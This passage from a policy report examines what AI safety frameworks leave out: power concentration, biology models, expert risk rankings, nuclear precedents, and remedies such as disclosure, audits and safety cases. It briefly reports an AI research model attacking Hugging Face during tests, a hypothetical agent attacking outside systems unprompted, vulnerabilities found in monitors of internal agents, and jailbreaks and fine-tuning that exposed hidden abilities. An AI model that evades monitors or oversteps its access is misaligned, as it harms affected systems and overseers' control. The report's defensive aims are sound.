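Concentration of power is the clearest example of a risk that could be severe but fits these frameworks poorly. A few companies or governments might gain so much wealth and control from AI that nobody else could check them. This could happen suddenly, as in the takeover that Stix and colleagues described, or gradually and legally.

A related worry is that people in general might lose influence, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises an analysis of how this could happen. Economies, states and cultures currently depend on human labour, thought and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, because workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces people in these roles, those in charge have less reason to listen to ordinary people, even if every model obeys its developer.

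A slow harm doesn't automatically fail the Forum's criteria, which require effects that are instantaneous "or potentially irreversible". A permanent loss of democratic control would meet the second condition. Marginal risk is the harder criterion to meet, because a slow change may come from hundreds of models and thousands of business decisions, with no single model making much difference.

Suppose each new model raises such a risk by 5%, and a framework requires action only when a model raises it by at least 10%. No model would trigger the framework, yet ten in a row would raise the risk by 63%. The definitions of catastrophe in California and New York exclude this kind of harm more firmly, because they require a single incident.

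Company frameworks may be the wrong place to address these problems. The paper reporting the expert survey argues that safeguards on individual models can't resolve them, and that they belong to competition policy, labour protection and government. A company can refuse to help a customer plan a coup, but it can't decide how a country should share the gains from automation. Excluding these problems is therefore reasonable if other institutions address them. One surveyed expert doubted that this would be easy, since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits and strengthen their position.

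How much weight to give slow harms is largely a matter of judgement. AI could plausibly erode human influence gradually, and each step resembles something that has happened with earlier technologies. But nobody has shown that AI is causing a lasting loss of influence, or convincingly estimated how far it could go. Slow change also leaves more time to respond than a pandemic would, though that advantage disappears if the people who would need to respond are the ones losing influence.

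### Specialised biological models

Developers train some models on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models, for example, to predict what a protein does or design a new one. The same abilities could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin.

A rule can miss a harm that its drafters meant to cover, and biology models are an example. Biological weapons are on nearly every list of severe risks, but the lists mostly apply to large general-purpose models. A biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be at 1% of California's computation threshold. If it were trained only on genetic data, California's law wouldn't cover it at any size.

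The usual safeguards also work badly for biological models. A chatbot can refuse a request to make a virus more infectious because it can recognise what the user wants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models can't recognise a user's intent or refuse requests. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, for example from restricting who can use it, controlling its training data and parameters, and monitoring its use.

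Specialised models are probably of little use to a novice, who wouldn't know what to ask for or what to do with the answer. This is a good reason to worry less about them than about a chatbot that explains every step. But that reason is getting weaker, because developers now build agents that connect language models to biological databases, design software and laboratory equipment. An agent could supply much of the expertise that the user lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore calls for safeguards on the whole system as well as on the underlying model.

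A framework that covers the language model may prevent some of this misuse, since the language model can still refuse. It would not help if the attacker used an open-weight language model without safeguards, or already had the skill to use the biology model directly. Few people have that skill, but they include those most able to make a weapon.

A broader definition could bring these models into scope. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed computing threshold, and includes models at the frontier of specialised fields. This definition suits a research report, but if a law used it, developers would find it harder to tell in advance whether the law applied to them.

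### Which risks experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. The levels ranged from negligible to catastrophic, which meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable.

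The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The third column covers a scenario in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and the fourth covers one in which they take practical, cost-effective measures. The last column compares the risks with the frameworks of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | With practical measures | Company frameworks |
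|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Mostly covered |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Mostly covered, apart from military use |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No threshold |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No threshold |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | No threshold |

The two risks with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe are the two that companies mostly cover, which supports the view that companies chose well. But companies set no threshold for the other three, and the estimate for one of them, concentration of power, is almost as high. Its 95% confidence interval is 12.1% to 24.8%, which overlaps heavily with the 16.9% to 26.4% interval for dangerous capabilities. The differences in average severity are too small to be meaningful.

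Five risks would remain above 10% even with practical measures. Companies mostly cover two of them, and the other three are concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The researchers also asked every expert, regardless of speciality, to pick three main concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. However, the persuasion experiments give little reason to expect a catastrophe from political persuasion alone.

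These percentages are probably too high. The researchers note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The experts also gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical measures in place. Those risks include exposure to toxic content and unequal performance between groups, and it is hard to imagine either causing a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Some experts may have spread their points across the scale because they were unsure.

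If specialists generally exaggerate risks, that would affect how high the ratings are more than how the risks rank. But a different group of specialists rated each risk, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so some differences between risks may reflect who answered.

The survey also gives little information about how bad each catastrophe would be, and the arithmetic above shows that severity can matter more than probability. A loss of $100 billion and the worldwide collapse of democracy both count as catastrophic. The researchers concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, concentration of power could account for more expected harm than its percentage suggests. Weapons could too, because the top severity level has no upper limit and includes threats to humanity's existence.

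The experts rated kinds of harm, while many exclusions depend on who uses a model or how its developer releases it. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a government's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using a public chatbot. The laws exclude the government's weapons, while companies test for the criminal's misuse, so we can't tell from the 21% figure how the risk divides between them. The experts also rated national security among the most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance. That is another reason to examine military use, though a sector's vulnerability to AI is different from harm caused by a military's own AI.

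### What nuclear safety studies missed

Nuclear power is a rare case in which regulators later examined risks that an influential study had left out or considered negligible. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was a pioneering attempt to calculate the chance of a severe reactor accident. About 60 people worked on it for three years. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

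The study left out most of the risk from sabotage because its researchers found no convincing way to estimate the probability. They analysed earthquakes, floods and tornadoes and concluded that these added very little risk. They didn't find fire to be an important cause of accidents either, even though a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems in March 1975, seven months before the final report.

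Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's basic method but were "unconvinced" that fires and earthquakes contributed so little to the total risk. They couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of that risk was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty.

In 1991 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every operating American nuclear plant to examine the risk from fires, earthquakes, high winds, floods and similar events. Its 2002 report, *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, reviews the 70 resulting submissions. Most plants estimated that fire would damage the core at least a tenth as often as internal failures, such as broken pipes and pumps. In about a quarter of the submissions, the estimate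 for fire was higher than the one for internal failures.

Earthquakes were also a significant source of risk. Among plants that calculated the yearly chance of core damage from earthquakes, the most common range was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which includes the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 for accidents of every kind. In one group of these studies, about a fifth of the reactors had an estimated risk from earthquakes at least as high as that from internal failures.

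High winds, floods and nearby transport accidents turned out to be small hazards. No submission identified a serious vulnerability to them, and most plants dismissed them after a fairly simple check. So the original researchers were roughly right about some of the hazards they had set aside and wrong about others, which became clear only when plants examined them.

The later figures are also uncertain. Many plants had little confidence in their fire estimates, some thought them too pessimistic, and the regulator didn't verify them. The figures also estimate how often a core might be damaged, not how many people would be hurt, so they can't show the share of expected harm. The examinations were still useful, because plants identified about 240 improvements against fire and 70% of plants proposed improvements against earthquakes.

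Similar calculations would be harder for AI. Nuclear engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, while the Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative and that any numbers often come from expert opinion. The nuclear plant examinations of the 1990s still left out sabotage, the closest parallel to deliberate misuse of AI.

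## Proposed remedies and their costs

US nuclear plants examined their fire and earthquake risks thoroughly only after a regulator asked them to. AI has no regulator with authority over every developer, so reformers have proposed other ways to deal with exclusions. Two have direct evidence from AI: testing how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model, and letting outside experts examine a company's systems. Most of the others are untried in AI, or companies have tried only parts of them.

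| Remedy | Main exclusion it addresses | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of exclusions | Exclusion by silence | Untried as a whole |
| Earlier triggers | Training and internal use | A few cases at single companies |
| Disclosure about internal models | Internal use | Partly tried |
| Tests of altered models | Downstream modification | Revealed a hidden ability in one model |
| Open-ended searches | Risks nobody has listed | A few useful finds |
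| Rules for developers | Model thresholds | Common in banking, mostly untried in AI |
| Outside auditors | Claims nobody has checked | Single reviews found faults, the new accord is untested |
| Safety cases | Unstated assumptions | Long use in other industries, with mixed results |
| Military inspectors | Military use | No public trial on AI targeting |

### A public list of exclusions

A developer could publish a list of what its framework leaves out, with a reason for each exclusion, a person responsible for it and a date for reconsidering it. An entry for a fictional company might look like this:

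| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What we leave out | Misuse safeguards on models that only employees use |
| Reason | Only 300 vetted employees have access, and refusals slow down security research |
| What this leaves uncovered | An agent that attacks outside systems without anyone asking it to |
| Who covers that instead | The security team monitors agents, but not yet during tests |
| Owner | Head of internal deployment |
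| Next review | March 1, 2027, or within a week of any serious security alert |

The third and fourth rows matter most because they would show whether anyone else is dealing with the danger. In this example, nobody is watching the agents during tests, and a reader could see that before an accident.

No major developer appears to publish a full list of this kind, and few of the companies in SaferAI's study justified their exclusions. California does something similar for its own law by requiring a named department to review the definitions every year.

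Writing the list of exclusions would probably take a few weeks of staff time a year. The legal risk may put companies off more. A written admission that a company knew about a gap could be used against it in court, so its lawyers would have a reason to make the entries vague. The list would contain only the exclusions that somebody had noticed, so it can reduce unstated exclusions but not eliminate them.

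### Triggers before public release

Many duties begin when a model is released to the public. They could instead begin when it reaches a certain level of ability, or when staff start to rely on it for sensitive work.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that would suit the second kind of trigger. It counts a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use the model. Under narrower definitions, a model stops counting as internal once it goes on sale, even if it still writes the company's training code.

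OpenAI has the clearest experience with a trigger based on a model's abilities, because its rule for Critical models led it to pause work on Astra before release. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company. A day is too short to find rare failures, but the example shows that a check before internal use need not delay a company's work for long.

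Earlier triggers require time and computing power, especially if the company has to repeat its tests whenever an internal model changes. They also come too late to make the first tests safe, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a company needs isolation and monitoring before those tests begin.

### Disclosure about internal models

California's law requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of internal risk to the state, but doesn't specify in detail which facts about the models to include. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories. Under their proposal, companies would publish general answers and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers.

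| Category | What companies would disclose | What they could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, benchmark scores, share of computing used by internal models | Exact use of computing power, and links between models until after release |
| Usage | Kinds of task, how long models work without human direction, how much of their work people review | Which parts of the training process use them, and with how much autonomy |
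| Safety mitigations | Types of monitoring, stress tests, results of misalignment tests | Details that would help someone evade a particular safeguard |
| Governance | Banned uses, number of staff with access, responses to bad behaviour | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think are useful and cheap to answer:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
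2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards do the internal models have?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues discuss a test of significance proposed by Delaney and others, under which a company would have to report again whenever something undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe. If little had changed, the quarterly report could be short.

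Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the cost. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Later reports could reuse material from the confidential summaries that state laws require.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't easily check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could be used against them later. This is reassuring only if the truth is likely to come out, and the company controls most of the evidence. Direct access is a better safeguard and has proved feasible. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine its most capable internal models.

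Disclosure could also have bad effects. A company that has to publish its findings may search less thoroughly for problems, and evidence of weak practices at one company may give its rivals an excuse to do no better. News that a competitor is moving computing power into automated research could speed up a race.

The proposed definition might also have missed the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The definition covers models that do privileged work for the company, but that model was being tested. A disclosure rule would need to cover tests in which a model can run code or reach a network.

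### Tests of altered models before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train a copy the way a capable attacker would and use the results to decide whether to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and found biology skills that the released model's refusals had hidden. This result is the best evidence for any of the nine remedies.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. A large company can match that in a test, but a small open-source team may not be able to. A government laboratory could run the test for them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the programme would use jailbreaks at least as strong as those it expected from attackers,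 and bring in independent assessors where feasible. Developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. For open models, the department would need to try further training the model as well as jailbreaking it.

As the gpt-oss and Kimi K3 results showed, such a test covers only attackers with the tools and budget that the testers assume. It also produces a dangerous model that somebody could steal, so the developer must guard or delete it.

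### Open-ended searches

A company could also fund a small team to look, without a checklist, for ways the company's models could cause serious harm, and could respond to each finding in writing. Meta's expert workshops are a start, but most of the companies in SaferAI's study made almost no commitment to this kind of search.

Limited searches have found real problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic discovered its oldest break-in while gathering records for an investigation of three others. But both searches concerned failures that people already worried about, so they are only indirect evidence that a company could find a new category of harm this way.

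Three weeks of one expert's time is a small commitment. Knowing when to stop is harder, because a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out risks, and a team with no checklist may come back with dozens of speculative scenarios. A fixed budget and a rule for ranking the findings would help.

If a search finds an urgent danger, existing rules may give the government no power to act. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, proposes federal standards for the most advanced AI and an emergency power to address imminent threats that those standards don't cover. Use of that power would be subject to prompt court review.

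The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why that review would be needed. According to *Check Before Launch*, a case for mandatory vetting by the think tank Third Way, the order came after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests, rather than after a systematic evaluation. An emergency power would be easier to trust if officials had to show a judge evidence that one model was more dangerous than others on the market.

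### Rules for developers instead of models

Whether the California and New York laws apply depends first on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A law could instead set a limit based on the developer, for example on its yearly spending on AI research. Once a company passed that limit, the rules would cover all its work on powerful models, including training, internal tests and versions made for governments. This would also cover a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue.

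Banking supervisors already take roughly this approach, examining a bank's finances and controls as a whole without waiting for it to launch a new product. ARI proposes something similar, in which the government would examine each covered developer from the outset. Existing state laws follow this approach only partly, because a company's size matters only once it has trained a frontier model.

The government would need permanent examiners skilled enough to understand the models, though they would have few companies to examine. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

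Rules for large developers do nothing about a criminal who retrains a downloaded model on rented computers, and they could burden a big company's harmless products. They are best suited to closing gaps inside a company, where a model moves between training, testing and release. A government would still need rules on models themselves to deal with open weights.

### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that addresses part of this problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee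 that receives their reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors could also start a month before the companies have the standards they are supposed to check.

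According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This wording suggests that auditors will check whether a company's controls work as planned, not whether they cover enough risks. If a company never intended to monitor for manipulation, an auditor could approve every control without mentioning manipulation.

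The accord does set a minimum scope. Companies must monitor their models during training as well as deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and make sure models don't hack systems in unintended ways. An auditor could therefore object if a company monitored nothing during training. A company may give its auditor a wider brief but doesn't have to.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A customer might mistake a good report on a few controls for approval of the whole system, so buyers need to know what the assessors excluded. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain from strict qualifications, but that doesn't make the argument about scope wrong.

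Outside experts have found important faults when companies gave them enough access. SecureBio, for example, showed how much GPT-6.2 Astra depended on its filters. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Both are good precedents for technical testing, but the companies took part voluntarily and may withdraw.

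Several proposals would make auditors more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, since companies now choose their own. ARI's proposal has the broadest scope, because its government examiners would check both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it.

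### The October proposals for federal testing

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, covers the federal testing scheme that Trump ordered in June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the secret benchmarks for hacking ability and alone decides which models meet them. The memo argues that nobody outside the government can catch mistakes.

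It recommends giving the tests to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres are separate from the government but do secret work for it, and AI companies don't fund them. A centre would test a model in a secure setting and report whether the model exceeded each benchmark, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The director would still decide. The government's system for approving cloud services already separates assessors from the officials who decide.

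The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which includes the memo's text, suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million in each later year. That would total $110 million to $275 million over five years. The memo says an extra assessor would cause delay, but that the gain in credibility would be worth it.

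The centres would make the results more reliable without widening the scheme. They would measure hacking ability against benchmarks that others had chosen, and their role in the memo doesn't include considering whether the scheme should cover open-weight models or other dangers.

The memo's second proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria, after public comment, for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models so they can protect critical infrastructure. The order gives no such criteria, and the proposal is meant to keep smaller infrastructure companies from being left out because they lack connections. Publishing criteria would take little effort and would make at least one exclusion in the scheme visible.

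A government test also needs consequences. The federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require an evaluation before release, but the agency couldn't block the release. A company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would offer little protection.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to state its assumptions, which gives reviewers something specific to challenge. For example, if a developer argues that a hacking test is safe because the model can't reach the internet, a reviewer could ask for proof. That assumption proved false at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and a proper review might have caught Anthropic's configuration error.

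A safety case can also expose exclusions that a framework leaves unstated. If a developer's argument holds only if no employee steals the model, the developer has to state that assumption and defend it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that misalignment tests could supply evidence for safety cases about internal use.

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, but these can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

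AI developers may be prone to the same mistake, since they write the argument and want to release the model. They also know less than aircraft engineers about how their product can fail. A good safety case takes a lot of expert time, and it is worth that time only if the reviewers are independent and can reject it.

### Inspectors for military use

Few of these measures would cover military use, because they mostly concern developers. A legislature could give a committee or an inspector with security clearance the right to see targeting records, software logs and the results of strikes. The inspector could then publish totals for AI recommendations, human rejections and mistaken strikes without naming any targets.

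National inspectors could cover software that recommends targets to people, which the UN talks on autonomous weapons may leave out. The basic arrangement would resemble the way legislatures already oversee intelligence agencies, through committees that see secret material. No such body appears to have published an audit of AI-assisted targeting.

The research centres in the October memo have staff with the right clearances and skills to inspect military use of AI. But the Defense Department sponsors them, and they must fully disclose their activities to their sponsors. That makes them reasonably independent of AI companies but not of the department, so an inspector of military use would need a separate budget and should report to the legislature.

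Armed forces could object that inspections might leak secrets or slow operations. Reviewing strikes afterwards would avoid most of the delay. A more serious worry is that the military might not cooperate. Members of Congress have had little success getting the Minab findings published, and an inspector without the power to demand documents would probably do no better.

### Objections to a wider scope

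Every added duty is harder for small developers to afford than for large ones. Desai warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller firms and leave gaps across the market. Governments could reduce the burden by sharing test facilities and matching duties to a model's abilities. Fully exempting small companies would be simpler, but it would also exempt those with dangerous models.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees information, but a weaker reason to have no outside review. Auditors in other industries routinely handle confidential material, and Charnock and colleagues propose similar secure channels for AI. Some details, such as how a monitor detects an attack, should stay out of public reports.

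A wider scope could also leave too little attention for each risk. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that a safety framework should focus on the highest-consequence risks, and the concerns it lists include weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI and loss of control. A company that replaced four careful tests with forty shallow ones might well become less safe. But checking whether a risk deserves a full test takes much less work than the test, as the operators of most nuclear plants found when they assessed high winds and floods.

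The most widely applicable objection is false assurance, because a document that seems complete may discourage people from looking further. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies would treat their list as a ceiling. Readers may also overlook limitations at the end of a report, as the trial of Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard suggested. An auditor could instead put the exclusions next to the main finding, for example: "The controls we tested worked. We did not test internal use or altered versions."
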